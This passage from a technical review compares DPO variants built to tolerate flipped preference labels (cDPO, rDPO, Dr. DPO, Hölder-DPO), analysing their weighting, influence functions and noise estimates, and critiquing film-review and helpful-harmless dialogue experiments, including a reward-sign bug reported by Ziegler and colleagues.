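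The simplified models are log-linear, which means training adjusts only the weights on a fixed set of features. The proof also assumes that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model before the flips, that rewards and parameters stay within fixed limits, and that the reference model's responses vary along every relevant feature. The film-review labels violate the Bradley-Terry assumption because the classifier always labels the higher-scoring review as preferred, however small the gap. rDPO is still unbiased there because the cancellation works for any clean label. For neural networks whose features change during training, the bound has an extra term that does not shrink with more data, so the square-root rate does not apply to the language models in the experiments.

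The theorem gives an upper bound on rDPO's error but no matching lower bound for DPO, so it does not prove that rDPO beats DPO on noisy labels. The subtraction used in rDPO also gives unbiased versions of IPO, SLiC and the reward-model loss in RLHF.

### Weighting pairs by the model's own probability

Dr. DPO needs no flip rate. Wu and colleagues start from log σ(z), the log-probability that the model gives to a pair's label. DPO averages this quantity with equal weight on every pair. Dr. DPO instead chooses the weights that make the average as high as possible, while keeping the weighted dataset within a fixed KL divergence of the original. Solving this problem gives each pair a weight proportional to exp(log σ(z)/β′), which is σ(z) to the power 1/β′. Substituting these weights back gives the loss

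L_Dr.DPO = −β′ log(mean of σ(z)^(1/β′))

A very large β′ makes the weights equal, so the loss becomes equivalent to DPO, while a small β′ concentrates training on the pairs the model already ranks the way their labels do. In an example from Wu and colleagues, one pair has a log-probability of −0.1 and a pair with a flipped label has −1.0. At β′ = 0.1, their relative weights are about 2 and 0. At the default of β′ = 1, they are about 1.4 and 0.6.

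The formula uses the most favourable weighting of the data, the one under which the labels look most plausible. The paper presents this as distributionally robust optimization, which normally means training against the worst weighting. Using the favourable weighting also undermines the guarantee stated by Wu and colleagues that, apart from sampling error, the Dr. DPO loss is an upper limit on the loss under an ideal weighting that discounts wrong labels. Their proof drops the loss's minus sign, and restoring it makes the Dr. DPO loss a lower limit, up to a constant. The method may still work, but support for it has to come from its gradient and from experiments.

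Hölder-DPO, from Fujisawa and colleagues, arrives at a similar weighting by another route. DPO is equivalent to fitting σ(z) to the observed labels by minimising a KL divergence, which is very sensitive to data that the model finds nearly impossible. Fujisawa and colleagues replace it with a density-power divergence, a measure from robust statistics in which an exponent γ controls how strongly the fit discounts such data. The exact formula contains an integral over all possible pairs. They approximate it with an average over the training data and minimise the mean of

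−(1 + γ)σ(z)^γ + γσ(z)^(1+γ)

Differentiating gives each pair a weight of γ(1 + γ)σ(z)^γ σ(−z)². For Dr. DPO, the weight is σ(z)^(1/β′) σ(−z) divided by the mean of σ(z)^(1/β′) over the dataset. The table compares the weights at several margins and omits that division, which rescales all of Dr. DPO's weights equally. A negative margin means that the model ranks the two responses in the opposite order from the label.

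| Margin z | DPO | cDPO (ε = 0.2) | rDPO (ε = 0.2) | Dr. DPO (β′ = 1) | Hölder-DPO (γ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.998 | 0.798 | 1.331 | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| −3 | 0.953 | 0.753 | 1.286 | 0.045 | 0.012 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.833 | 0.250 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 0.047 | −0.153 | 0.381 | 0.045 | 0.012 |

DPO, cDPO and rDPO give the most weight to labels to which the model assigns a low probability. At these default settings, Dr. DPO and Hölder-DPO give those labels no more weight than labels with a high probability, and give the most weight to pairs near z = 0. All margins are zero when training begins, so these two methods initially weight wrong and right labels equally. Both depend on the model learning the general pattern before it fits the exceptions.

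The default settings also explain why these two methods do not need ε. Dr. DPO at β′ = 1 maximises the mean of g = σ(z), and Hölder-DPO at γ = 2 maximises the mean of g = 3σ(z)² − 2σ(z)³. In both cases, flipping a label turns g into 1 − g, so averaging over random flips gives ε + (1 − 2ε)g. When ε is below 50 percent, this average is largest where the mean of g on clean labels is largest, so with unlimited data the flips leave the best model unchanged.

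The drawback is that the best model is too certain. When one response in a pair wins 74 percent of the labels, both objectives keep improving as the margin grows. They treat a 90 percent preference with 20 percent of labels flipped the same as a true 74 percent preference with no flips.

### Influence functions and the dispute over Dr. DPO

Fujisawa and colleagues compare the losses with influence functions, a tool from robust statistics. An influence function measures how fast the fitted parameters move when a tiny share of bad data enters a clean dataset:

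influence = the size of ∂θ*(ε)/∂ε at ε = 0

where θ*(ε) stands for the parameters that training would reach with a share ε of flipped pairs. For these losses, the influence is proportional to the average gradient on the flipped pairs, adjusted for the curvature of the loss.

A list of heights illustrates what the measure captures. If someone types 1,700 centimetres instead of 170, the mean shifts a great deal, and a larger error would shift it further. The median shifts only by a small, limited amount. Once a value is extreme enough, its influence on a "redescending" estimator shrinks towards zero. In preference training, the extreme case is a flipped pair whose label a well-trained model gives a probability close to zero, so that z tends to −∞.

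In that limit, the gradient weight tends to 1 for DPO, 1 − ε for cDPO and (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε) for rDPO, and it grows without bound for IPO. The weight does not tend to zero for any of these losses, so none is redescending. Hölder-DPO is redescending because its weight includes the factor σ(z)^γ, which tends to zero. Fujisawa and colleagues conclude that no earlier method has this property, including Dr. DPO, whose weight has the same limit as DPO's.

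That conclusion conflicts with Dr. DPO's gradient, in which the weight also contains a power of σ(z). Dr. DPO divides each pair's σ(z)^(1/β′) by an average, which in the gradient covers the whole dataset. The proof in Fujisawa and colleagues' appendix instead averages over the flipped pairs alone when it analyzes their influence. If every flipped pair becomes extreme, the numerator and the average shrink together, so the mean weight stays at 1 by construction. With the average over the whole dataset, as in Wu and colleagues' derivation, the clean pairs keep the denominator well above zero, so an extreme flipped pair's weight approaches zero and Dr. DPO is redescending as well. For example, if the denominator is 0.8, a flipped pair with z = −6 and β′ = 1 gets a relative weight of about 0.003.

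The flip-aware loss that Chowdhury and colleagues did not adopt also has this property, but the comparison leaves it out. At ε = 0.2, its weight falls from 0.12 at z = −3 to 0.007 at z = −6. Hölder-DPO is therefore less unusual in this respect than Fujisawa and colleagues suggest.

An influence function also describes only the effect of a very small amount of contamination, whereas the experiments flip up to 40 percent of labels. To cover heavier contamination, Fujisawa and colleagues assume that the true model gives flipped labels a probability close to zero. This assumption is reasonable when a flip ranks a scathing review above a glowing one, but not when both reviews are lukewarm.

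The same assumption supports Hölder-DPO's estimate of the noise rate. With all averages taken over the training pairs, the estimated share of clean labels is

mean of σ(z) × mean of σ(z)^γ / mean of σ(z)^(1+γ)

If the model gives every clean label a probability of 1 and every flipped label a probability of 0, this formula returns the exact share of clean labels. However, it cannot distinguish corrupted labels from sincere minority votes. If nobody flips any labels, but annotators honestly split 90 to 10 on every pair and the model learns those probabilities exactly, the formula gives a noise estimate of about 9 percent at γ = 2.

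### Where real annotators depart from the assumptions

When annotators err mostly on close calls, rather than equally often on every pair, their errors do little harm to the order that ordinary DPO learns. Im and Li also analyse labels that become less reliable as the reward gap narrows, and their result holds with negligible changes for a model of Llama's size. The corrections fit such errors less well. At ε = 0.2, rDPO assumes that agreement cannot exceed 80 percent on any kind of pair. If annotators agree 98 percent of the time on clear-cut pairs, no finite margin minimises the loss, and training keeps increasing the margin indefinitely. Dr. DPO and Hölder-DPO discount labels that strongly contradict the model's preferences, but they give the most weight to pairs near z = 0, where these annotators make most of their mistakes.

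Biases that annotators share are a more serious problem. Suppose annotators choose a confident wrong answer over a hesitant correct one 60 percent of the time. The flip rate for such pairs then exceeds one half, even if the average over the dataset is 20 percent. More data only makes the model more confident in the wrong order, and the corrections amplify the error. rDPO with ε = 0.2 raises the 60 percent preference to 67 percent, while Dr. DPO and Hölder-DPO at their defaults push it towards 100 percent. Im and Li expect their theorem to hold with the average flip rate when each pair has its own flip probability, because their proof limits the number of flips. This can be true only if the flips are spread evenly over the data.

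The guarantees also assume that labels are independent. In practice, one annotator labels many pairs and may misread the instructions in the same way each time. These repeated errors do not cancel out as independent errors would, so a dataset can contain less information than the same number of independent labels.

Finally, these methods assume that each comparison has one right answer, or at least one true probability that all annotators share. Fujisawa and colleagues acknowledge that their approach treats the majority view as the truth and filters out minority views as noise. They consider this acceptable for removing toxic content or teaching a model to follow instructions, but inappropriate for questions of opinion. If 30 percent of annotators prefer a blunt answer to a medical question and 70 percent prefer a gentle one, neither group is wrong, but a method that discounts implausible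 labels will gradually stop learning from the 30 percent.

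## Sentiment generation: experiments with a known true reward

### Training on 40 percent flipped labels

Chowdhury and colleagues tested the corrected losses on film reviews. They generated pairs with GPT-2-large and scored them with SiEBERT, much as Rafailov and colleagues had, but they used the first 20 tokens of each IMDb review as the prompt and kept a pair only if its two scores differed by more than 0.1. That left 10,000 pairs for training and 2,000 for evaluation. They then flipped labels at random with probability 0.4.

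Every method in the DPO family started from GPT-2-large and trained for 1,000 steps on batches of 16 pairs, with β at 0.1. One pass through the data takes 625 steps, so training used each pair once or twice. The table gives the mean score of the generated reviews at three points in training. The last two columns compare the final standard deviation with the largest possible for that mean.

| Method | Step 200 | Step 400 | Step 1,000 | Standard deviation, step 1,000 | Largest possible |
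|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clean labels | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| rDPO | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| SLiC | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| DPO | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| cDPO | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| IPO | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

Scores between 0 and 1 with a mean of m cannot have a standard deviation above √(m(1 − m)), and they reach that limit only if every score is exactly 0 or 1. The four damaged models come very close to the limit, so the other three models' scores, like DPO's, are almost all near 0 or 1. Even allowing for rounding, no more than about 4 percent of DPO's reviews can have scored near 0.5. DPO wrote a negative review about 12 percent of the time, cDPO 17 percent and IPO 18 percent.

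The standard deviation describes how much reward varies between reviews, so "0.88 ± 0.32" does not mean that DPO's true mean might be 0.56. If each mean comes from 2,000 reviews, its sampling error is only about 0.007. On the same assumption, rDPO wrote no scathing reviews, because even one would have raised its standard deviation from 0.00 to 0.02.

Sampling error does not include variation between training runs, which the paper does not report. That variation could be large. DPO's mean fell from 0.93 to 0.72 between steps 200 and 400, then recovered to 0.88 by step 600 and stayed there. The dip came during the first pass through the data, before any flipped pair was repeated, so memorising the flips is an unlikely cause. The learning rate of 0.001 is a more likely cause, since it is 2,000 times the rate that Wu and colleagues used for dialogue. cDPO was 0.10 ahead of DPO at step 400 but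 0.05 behind at step 1,000, so small differences among the damaged methods are not very reliable. rDPO's lead is more convincing because it appears at all five checkpoints in the paper.

### Why the losses finish in this order

Without flips, 100 percent of labels favour the review that SiEBERT scores higher. After the flips, 60 percent do. Each loss then has a margin at which the gradients from the correct and flipped labels cancel, and with unlimited data training would stop there.

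For DPO this margin is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. For IPO, which minimises 0.6(z − ½)² + 0.4(z + ½)², it is 0.10. SLiC's loss falls as the margin grows until z = 1, where correctly labelled pairs stop contributing to it. With the true flip rate, cDPO has a target preference of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, a margin of only 0.08. With the same rate, rDPO's margin grows without limit because rDPO recovers the clean preference of 100 percent.

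The margins rank, from largest to smallest, rDPO, SLiC, DPO, then IPO and cDPO almost level. The final scores fall in the same order, with IPO and cDPO 0.01 apart. A margin of z multiplies the odds of a positive review by e^(z/β), which is about 58 for DPO, 2.7 for IPO and 2.2 for cDPO. If half of the reference model's reviews are positive, DPO would then write 98 percent positive reviews, IPO 73 percent and cDPO 69 percent. The measured scores are much closer together, presumably because a short run on 10,000 pairs does not reach the balance point. The calculation still explains why cDPO does worse than no correction. It softens its target to allow for doubtful labels, although the clean labels on this task are not in doubt.

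rDPO also benefits from sentiment being easy to learn. Flipping 40 percent of the labels multiplies the number of pairs needed by about 25, so the 3,200 noisy pairs in the first 200 steps carry roughly as much information as 128 clean ones, which was evidently enough for this task.

Ziegler and colleagues found something similar with real human labels on their book excerpts. Labellers chose the most positive of four continuations, and two labellers agreed only 38 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for random choice. Yet 5,000 comparisons worked about as well as 20,000, and people preferred the resulting model's text to the original model's 88 percent of the time. A language model trained on a great deal of text can already distinguish cheerful passages from gloomy ones, so the labels only have to indicate which kind to write.

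### The same flips with a separate reward model

Chowdhury and colleagues repeated the comparison with PPO. They trained a reward model for 1,000 steps on the preference data, then ran PPO for one pass over the training set. Clean labels gave a mean reward of 0.99. With 40 percent of labels flipped, the mean was 0.78 with the ordinary reward-model loss, 0.87 with the conservative loss and 0.94 with the robust loss. The standard deviations are again almost as large as these means allow, so nearly all reviews scored close to 0 or 1, and about 22, 13 and 6 percent were negative.

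With PPO, the robust loss recovered 16 of the 21 points lost to the flips, whereas with DPO it recovered all 11. The conservative loss lowered DPO's score by 5 points but raised PPO's by 9. The PPO gain is a partial repair, although the paper's text treats both families as showing the same pattern, with the conservative loss unable to mitigate the noise. The gain is also consistent with earlier work by Wang and colleagues (2024), which the paper cites as having found this loss useful for training reward models on noisy data.

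The difference may arise because a softened target discourages the reward model from fitting individual flipped labels, while PPO can still optimize strongly for the small reward differences that remain. In DPO, the softened target applies to the language model itself. With one reported run per method, chance could also explain the difference, as well as the apparent fragility of plain PPO, which ended 10 points below plain DPO on equally noisy labels.

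### Flipped labels compared with a weak starting model

Wu and colleagues also used GPT-2-large and SiEBERT but plotted reward against KL divergence. With β at 0.1, the slower growth in KL at flip rates of 10 and 30 percent came with a lower reward. They tried several values of β with 40 percent of labels flipped, since a lower β lets the model move further from the reference model, but none brought the reward back to the level of clean training.

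Shrunken margins alone cannot explain this result. At β = 0.01, a margin of 0.41 would multiply the odds of a positive review by more than 10¹⁷, so a model that reached DPO's balance point would write almost only positive reviews. The models fell short of this. With limited data, a model probably also learns accidental patterns from the pairs that happened to be flipped, and a lower β lets it follow those patterns further.

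A lower β does help when the labels are right and the reference model is poor. In the pointwise-noise experiments of Wu and colleagues, which weakened only the reference model, the model with good fine-tuning data earned more reward at small KL values, but beyond a KL of about 10 the two curves met. When all the fine-tuning text was of low quality, β = 0.01 gave better results than β = 0.1. Their theory expresses the best β as

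β* = √(V / 2η)

where V is the variance of the reward under the reference model and η is the KL divergence allowed. A reference model that needs four times as much movement therefore calls for half the β. With correct labels, moving further from a bad starting point repairs it. With flipped labels, the same freedom also amplifies the errors.

This comparison measures each model's KL from its own reference model, so two models at a KL of 10 may write quite different text. A KL of 10 is also far more than a model needs to write only positive reviews. The smallest KL that achieves this comes from keeping the reference model's positive reviews in their original proportions and dropping the rest. That KL is log 2, or about 0.7, if half the reviews are positive, and about 3 for an opening so negative that only one continuation in twenty is positive. Most of the KL beyond that must come from changes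 in something other than whether a review is positive, such as its style or fluency, which SiEBERT does not score.

Wu and colleagues compared Dr. DPO with DPO at several values of β, with 0 and 40 percent of labels flipped and β′ left at its default of 1. Dr. DPO reached higher rewards, and its results depended less on β. Its weighting suits film reviews because a model learns early to tell praise from complaint and can then give less weight to labels that contradict what it has learned.

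### A rerun with ten seeds

Fujisawa and colleagues repeated the film-review experiment in 2025 with the same kind of prompts, the same filter and the same number of pairs. They flipped 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent of the training labels and ran each setting with ten random seeds. Hölder-DPO had the highest average reward at every flip rate, ahead of DPO, cDPO, rDPO and Dr. DPO. At 40 percent its mean was 0.942, so rDPO scored below that, compared with 0.99 in the earlier test.

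| | Chowdhury and colleagues | Fujisawa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training pairs | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| β | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Training steps | 1,000 | About 940 |
| Pairs per step | 16 | 32 |
| Passes through the data | 1.6 | 3 |
| Results reported | One score per method | Mean of ten seeds |

β cannot explain the gap, and neither can the number of steps. Extra passes give a model more chances to memorise flips, and rDPO is vulnerable to this because its loss has no lower bound. But in the earlier experiment rDPO had reached 0.99 within a third of one pass. In the rerun the baselines levelled off early, which suggests that they never got that high in the first place.

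The size of each training step is a more likely cause. Fujisawa and colleagues found that smaller batches raised the average reward, which they attribute to the larger number of updates in a fixed number of passes. If so, some of their models had not finished learning the task. The learning rate of 0.001 in the earlier experiment would have moved a model much further with each update.

The flip rate that rDPO assumes also matters. The true rate on these pairs is 0.4, and if rDPO assumes that rate, its target margin has no upper limit. The target falls to 1.10 if it assumes 0.3, and to 0.51 if it assumes 0.1, the value that worked best for rDPO on the dialogue data. Plain DPO's target is 0.41, so assuming a cautiously low rate in the rerun would have removed most of rDPO's advantage.

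Two smaller differences could contribute. An average over ten seeds includes the bad runs, so nine runs at 0.99 and one at 0.50 average 0.94. The rerun's generation settings also penalised repeated words and barred any sequence of four tokens from appearing twice, so a model that had learned to repeat one enthusiastic phrase could not keep doing so.

The rerun is the better guide to typical performance because its averages do not depend on one lucky seed. The earlier result of 0.99 shows that rDPO can completely undo the effect of randomly flipping 40 percent of the labels under favourable conditions, including that the experimenters knew the flip rate.

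Part of Hölder-DPO's lead over Dr. DPO may come from how the rerun split its batches and not from the loss itself. Dr. DPO divides each pair's weight by an average, and the code that Wu and colleagues published takes this average over the batch in memory. In the rerun, an effective batch of 32 consisted of eight groups of four pairs. If the code computed the average separately for each group, a flipped pair would sometimes share its group only with other flipped pairs and keep its full weight. If the model gave correct labels a probability of 0.95 and flipped labels 0.05, with 40 percent of pairs flipped, the average relative weight of a flipped pair would be about 0.17 with groups of four, against 0.085 with an average over the whole dataset. Hölder-DPO needs no such division, so small groups would not affect it in this way.

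### Estimating how many labels were flipped

Film reviews are also useful for testing Hölder-DPO's estimate of the noise rate, because the experimenter knows the true rate. Fujisawa and colleagues then sort the training pairs by the probability that the trained model assigns to their labels, and flag the lowest ones until the flagged share equals the estimated noise rate. The procedure uses no clean validation data.

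The estimates were accurate up to a flip rate of 20 percent, then levelled off. The next table shows the results for different values of the exponent γ with 40 percent of labels flipped. The last two columns are calculated from the others, based on about 4,000 flipped pairs out of 10,000.

| γ | Mean score | Estimated noise rate | Flagged pairs that were flips | Share of all flips flagged | Noise left after removing flagged pairs |
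|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.898 | 25% | 64% | 40% | 32% |
| 2 | 0.942 | 24% | 93% | 55% | 24% |
| 4 | 0.945 | 31% | 89% | 69% | 18% |
| 6 | 0.956 | 41% | 83% | 86% | 10% |
| 8 | 0.947 | 44% | 79% | 86% | 10% |

At the default of γ = 2, the method is correct on 93 percent of the pairs it flags, but it misses almost half of the flips. Deleting the flagged pairs would still leave 24 percent noise in the training data. With γ = 6, the method finds most of the flips but wrongly flags about 690 good pairs instead of 170. Fujisawa and colleagues describe a trade-off between estimating the noise rate well and flagging precisely. For cleaning a dataset, γ = 6 looks clearly better here, and it also gave the highest reward.

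A user with real data could not know this, because an estimate of 24 percent at the default setting is compatible with a true rate of either 24 or 40 percent. Choosing γ well requires knowing the true rate, which is what the procedure is supposed to estimate.

The estimate is low because the formula is exact only for a model that is certain about every label. Suppose instead that the model gives correct labels a probability of 0.75 and flipped labels 0.25. With a true rate of 40 percent and γ = 2, the formula then returns 23 percent, close to what the experiment found. Such a model still ranks every flipped pair below every correct one, so the flagging can be precise even when the estimate of the total is far too low. Fujisawa and colleagues likewise link the levelling-off to the trained model's poorer fit at high flip rates.

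### What happened when a bug reversed the reward

Random flips leave most labels correct, but Ziegler and colleagues describe an accident that inverted the whole reward. They were using human judgments to train a model to continue book excerpts in a "positive and happy" manner when a code change reversed the reward's sign.

The bug reversed the sign of the whole training objective and, separately, the sign of the KL penalty within it. The two reversals cancelled for the penalty, so only the reward stayed reversed. The model therefore kept writing fluent text while being trained to minimize reward. Reversing the objective alone would have rewarded the model for moving away from natural language, which usually produces gibberish.

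The labellers' instructions determined what that was. Labellers had to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive content as strongly negative and never choose it, even if it expressed a positive attitude. The model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after the run had finished. They suggested giving labellers something like the cord that Toyota's factory workers can pull to stop a production line.

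No corrected loss addresses this kind of fault, because the human labels were fine and the error came later, in the code. Its effect resembles flipping every label, which corresponds to a noise rate of ε = 1. The factor 1 − 2ε is then −1, and the model learns the opposite of the intended preference as effectively as it would learn the intended one from clean labels. The KL penalty keeps the text readable whatever its content, so it does not prevent this either.

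With film reviews, an automatic check could catch such a bug quickly and stop the run, because SiEBERT's mean score would drop towards 0 within a few hundred steps. The damage would also look milder, since the model would only write negative reviews instead of positive ones. In Ziegler's task, human labellers favoured cheerful text and marked down explicit content, so the reversal made producing explicit content the model's main goal.

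### How the design of the task affects the results

SiEBERT rates only sentiment, so its score could not reveal that kind of harm. Dialogue labels reflect several qualities, and the film-review results do not show which of them noise would damage first.

The filter on the training pairs makes the task even easier. SiEBERT scores most of the generated reviews near 0 or 1, so requiring a difference of at least 0.1 leaves mainly pairs of one positive and one negative review. If an experimenter flips the label on such a pair, the label clearly contradicts the text. Dr. DPO and Hölder-DPO are designed to discount such labels, which are also the easiest for a trained model to identify as wrong. Annotators also make mistakes when they hesitate between two similar reviews, such as two mildly favourable ones, but the filter removes most of those pairs. The success of these methods on film reviews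 is therefore closer to a best case than to an average one.

Clean DPO and rDPO both reached the top of the scale within 200 steps, so the remaining 800 steps could not show which was better. Ziegler and colleagues avoided such a ceiling in an early experiment by using a classifier's log-odds as the reward instead of its probability. On that scale 0.99 becomes 4.6 and 0.999 becomes 6.9, but the scale also rewards ever more extravagant praise. They also estimated the highest reward attainable at each KL by sampling many continuations from the original model and giving more weight to the better ones. Comparing a noisy run with such a curve would show how far its reward fell below the maximum at the same KL.

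All of these film-review results come from GPT-2-large, which has only 774 million parameters. A larger model might tolerate flips better, as in Im and Li's experiments. But it could also memorise flipped pairs more easily, especially over several passes through only 10,000 pairs.

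## Injected label errors in helpful-harmless dialogue training

Dialogue has no equivalent of SiEBERT to supply a true score. Some experimenters therefore discard the human labels and use a reward model to label the better reply in each pair. Others add flips to the human labels, which already contain errors.

### A reward model as the source of truth

Gao and colleagues replaced the human labels with simulated ones. They fine-tuned T5-Large (770 million parameters) on the chosen replies to serve as the reference model, and trained T5-XXL (11 billion parameters) on the preference pairs to serve as the reward model. The reference model then wrote eight new replies to each prompt, which the researchers grouped at random into four pairs. They treated the reply with the higher reward score in each pair as the truly better one. They then generated labels with one of three simulated sources of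 error: random flips, unreliable judgment of close pairs, or an imperfect copy of the reward scores.

The noise rate in this experiment is exact, at least by the reward model's standard, because no human had labelled the new pairs. Errors in the original data could still affect the reward model's judgments and weaken the reference model, but they do not add to the noise rate. Gao and colleagues say they used the helpful subset, with 161,000 training and 9,000 test pairs. However, *Progressively Label Enhancement for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) gives almost the same numbers for the full dataset, so the experiment may have included harmlessness conversations too.

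To compare the three sources of label error fairly, the researchers tuned each one to the same overall noise rates, from 5 to 50 percent in steps of 5 points. They raised each source's setting by 0.01 at a time until the target share of 1,000 sampled labels was wrong. They then trained with DPO at β = 0.5 and measured the win rate against the reference model.

Performance degraded slowly below 30 percent label noise and rapidly above 40 percent. Training did net harm only at 50 percent.

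A simplified case gives a curve of similar shape. Suppose half of the reference model's replies are good and half are bad, and clean labels always favour the good one. With random flips and unlimited data, DPO multiplies the odds of a good reply by

((1 − ε)/ε)^(1/β)

At β = 0.5, good replies would make up 99 percent of the simplified model's output at 10 percent noise, 94 percent at 20, 84 percent at 30, 69 percent at 40 and 50 percent at 50. The share falls by 5 points between 10 and 20 percent noise, and by 19 points between 40 and 50. At 50 percent noise, the simplified model matches the reference model, whereas Gao's models ended below it. Training on a finite set of meaningless labels still changes a model, and a random change to a competent model probably does more harm than good.

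### Why three sources of error did similar harm

Gao and colleagues found no significant difference between the three sources of noise at any given noise rate, and they concluded that the rate of errors matters, not their type. This is a little surprising, because mislabeling two nearly equal replies should do less harm than mislabeling a good reply and a terrible one.

The researchers' noise settings suggest part of the answer. At 20 percent noise, the source that errs on close calls mislabels 41 percent of pairs with a reward gap of 0.2 but only 2 percent of pairs with a gap of 2. To reach 40 percent noise, the researchers had to raise γ from 0.53 to 2.45, which changes those error rates to 48 and 31 percent. The errors are then spread more evenly across easy and hard pairs, much as random flips are. An experiment like this has little chance of detecting a difference between the sources,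 because they differ most at low noise rates, where none of them does much damage, and are similar at high rates, where the damage is large.

Real annotators may also favour long or confident replies, but none of the three sources is biased towards these or any other recognisable kind of reply, apart from what the reward itself measures.

### Remedies that failed and one that worked

Gao and colleagues tried a stronger KL penalty, reasoning that a model kept close to its reference would learn less from wrong labels. It generally did not help, and on a second task, summarising Reddit posts, it sometimes hurt. The simplified case above shows why. Flipped labels weaken the push towards good replies, and a stronger penalty weakens it further. Raising β from 0.5 to 1 lowers the share of good replies at 40 percent noise from 69 to 60 percent, and also lowers it at every other noise rate below 50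 percent.

They also raised the dropout rate, the share of the network's internal signals that training randomly switches off to discourage memorisation. Higher dropout significantly reduced the win rate. Like the KL penalty, dropout limits learning from correct labels as well as wrong ones.

Filtering the data worked better. For each pair, the researchers computed a confidence score

c = σ(reward of the better reply − reward of the worse reply)

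and discarded pairs below a threshold. The score runs from 0.5 for a tie to nearly 1 for an obvious choice. It depends only on how far apart the two replies are, and takes no account of whether the label is right. A threshold of 0.8 keeps only pairs with a reward gap above 1.39, which meant throwing away more than half of the data. The researchers did not replace the lost pairs, yet this threshold significantly improved the win rate at every noise rate for the two sources that err more on close pairs.

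With 20 percent noise, a pair at that threshold has a 7 percent chance of a wrong label if annotators err on close calls, and a 14 percent chance if the errors come from imperfect scores. With 40 percent noise, the chances rise to 36 and 40 percent, so the filter removes far fewer errors where they matter most. A threshold of 0.99 lowered the win rate in every condition because too little data remained.

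The filter did not help against random label flips. These flips are as likely on obvious pairs as on close ones, so the data left after filtering had the same noise rate as before.

Gao and colleagues computed the confidence from the true reward model, which no practitioner has. Anyone who had it could relabel every pair and train without noise. The experiment therefore measures how much perfect knowledge of each pair's difficulty would help. A developer would have to estimate that difficulty, perhaps from the agreement among several reward models. If those models had learned from the same faulty labels, they could agree strongly on the wrong preference.

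### Adding flips to labels that are already wrong

Most other experiments on this dataset keep the human labels. Because some flips correct existing errors, injecting flips at a rate p into data with a share e of wrong labels brings the total to

e + (1 − 2e)p

If 25 percent of the labels are already wrong, flipping 20 percent of all labels leaves 20 percent of pairs with their original errors and makes another 15 percent wrong, for a total of 35 percent. Flipping 40 percent leaves 15 percent and adds 30 percent, for a total of 45 percent. An axis from 0 to 40 percent therefore covers real noise rates from 25 to 45 percent.

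At p = 50 percent, the total error rate is 50 percent regardless of how many errors already existed, because the labels are then random. The same arithmetic applies at higher values of p. *TPMM-DPO* (2026), which tests random flips on the helpful data, describes a flip probability of 1 as reversing every preference label. If a quarter of the original labels were wrong, reversing them all would leave 75 percent wrong, because the existing errors would be corrected.

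Wu and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this type, training Pythia-2.8B with up to 40 percent of the labels randomly flipped. The table shows their held-out accuracy at each level of total noise. The third column applies the (1 − 2ε)² rule to the about 161,000 training pairs, assuming that the existing errors are also random.

| Injected flips | Total wrong, if 25% were wrong before | Equivalent number of clean pairs | DPO | rDPO | Dr. DPO |
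|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | 40,000 | 63.6% | 64.4% | 66.2% |
| 10% | 30% | 26,000 | 62.3% | 62.7% | 65.4% |
| 20% | 35% | 14,000 | 61.3% | 62.5% | 64.2% |
| 30% | 40% | 6,400 | 58.5% | 60.6% | 62.7% |
| 40% | 45% | 1,600 | 55.2% | 57.1% | 58.8% |

DPO's measured accuracy fell 8.4 points between no added flips and 40 percent flips, but the test labels also contain errors, which make measured differences smaller than the true ones. If 25 percent of the test labels are wrong at random, DPO's true accuracy fell from about 77 to 60 percent and Dr. DPO's from about 82 to 68 percent. Dr. DPO's measured lead of 3 to 4 points at most flip rates would then be a true lead of 5 to 8 points. Sampling error on the 8,550 test pairs is about 1 point either way, so Dr. DPO's lead is probably not due to chance in the choice of test pairs, but rDPO's half-point advantage at 10 percent flips could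 be. cDPO's accuracy was almost the same as DPO's, at 63.5 percent without added flips and 55.3 percent with 40 percent flips, and its win rate was lower than DPO's in both conditions.

Because injected errors compound with errors already in the data, rDPO corrects only the injected ones if it assumes the injected rate. Suppose clean labels would favour one reply 100 percent of the time and existing errors have reduced this to 75. With the exact injected rate and unlimited data, rDPO recovers 75 percent, whether the experimenter injected 10, 20 or 40 percent. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) describes a test on this data in which cDPO and rDPO receive "the noise rate of the dataset". An experimenter can know only the injected rate exactly here, and a developer with real data has no such known rate.

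Accuracy and text quality also diverged for IPO, another loss in Wu's experiment. Its accuracy averaged about 4 percent higher than DPO's in relative terms, but with no added flips it won only 50.8 percent of comparisons with the dataset's chosen replies, against 54.4 percent for DPO. On MT-Bench, a set of general questions with answers judged by GPT-4, IPO was slightly better than DPO after training on the original labels and worse after training with 40 percent flips. Only Dr. DPO beat DPO in both cases.

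The best value of Dr. DPO's parameter β′ fell as the flip rate rose, as its weighting would suggest, but Dr. DPO with the default value of 1 still beat plain DPO at every flip rate tested.

Wrong labels can also weaken the reference model. Wu and colleagues isolated this effect by mixing rejected replies into the fine-tuning data and leaving the preference pairs unchanged. As with film reviews, the best β was lower when the reference model was worse. The β that gave the highest win rate fell as they mixed in more rejected replies. In a real dataset, though, the same wrong label would affect both fine-tuning and preference training.

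### Golden HH and the problem of easy flips

Golden HH, the curated version that replaces low-quality replies with GPT-4's, avoids much of the compounding of injected and existing label errors. GPT-4's reply is usually better than the rejected reply from an older model, so few labels should be wrong at the start, and injecting errors into 40 percent of them should leave roughly 40 percent wrong.

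Fujisawa and colleagues used the 42,500 training pairs in the helpful-harmless dialogue dataset to test Hölder-DPO on two small models, Qwen-2.5-1.5B and Phi-2. They randomly flipped 0 to 40 percent of the preference labels and ran ten seeds per setting. A judge model compared each model's reply with the dataset's chosen reply, which GPT-4 had written. Hölder-DPO had the highest win rate on both models, ahead of DPO, cDPO, rDPO and Dr. DPO. With Phi-2, it was the only method to pass 50 percent, meaning the judge slightly preferred its replies to GPT-4's. The paper calls the measure a GPT-4 win rate, but the judge was GPT-4.1 nano, a much smaller model in that family, so this is weak evidence that Phi-2 had matched GPT-4.

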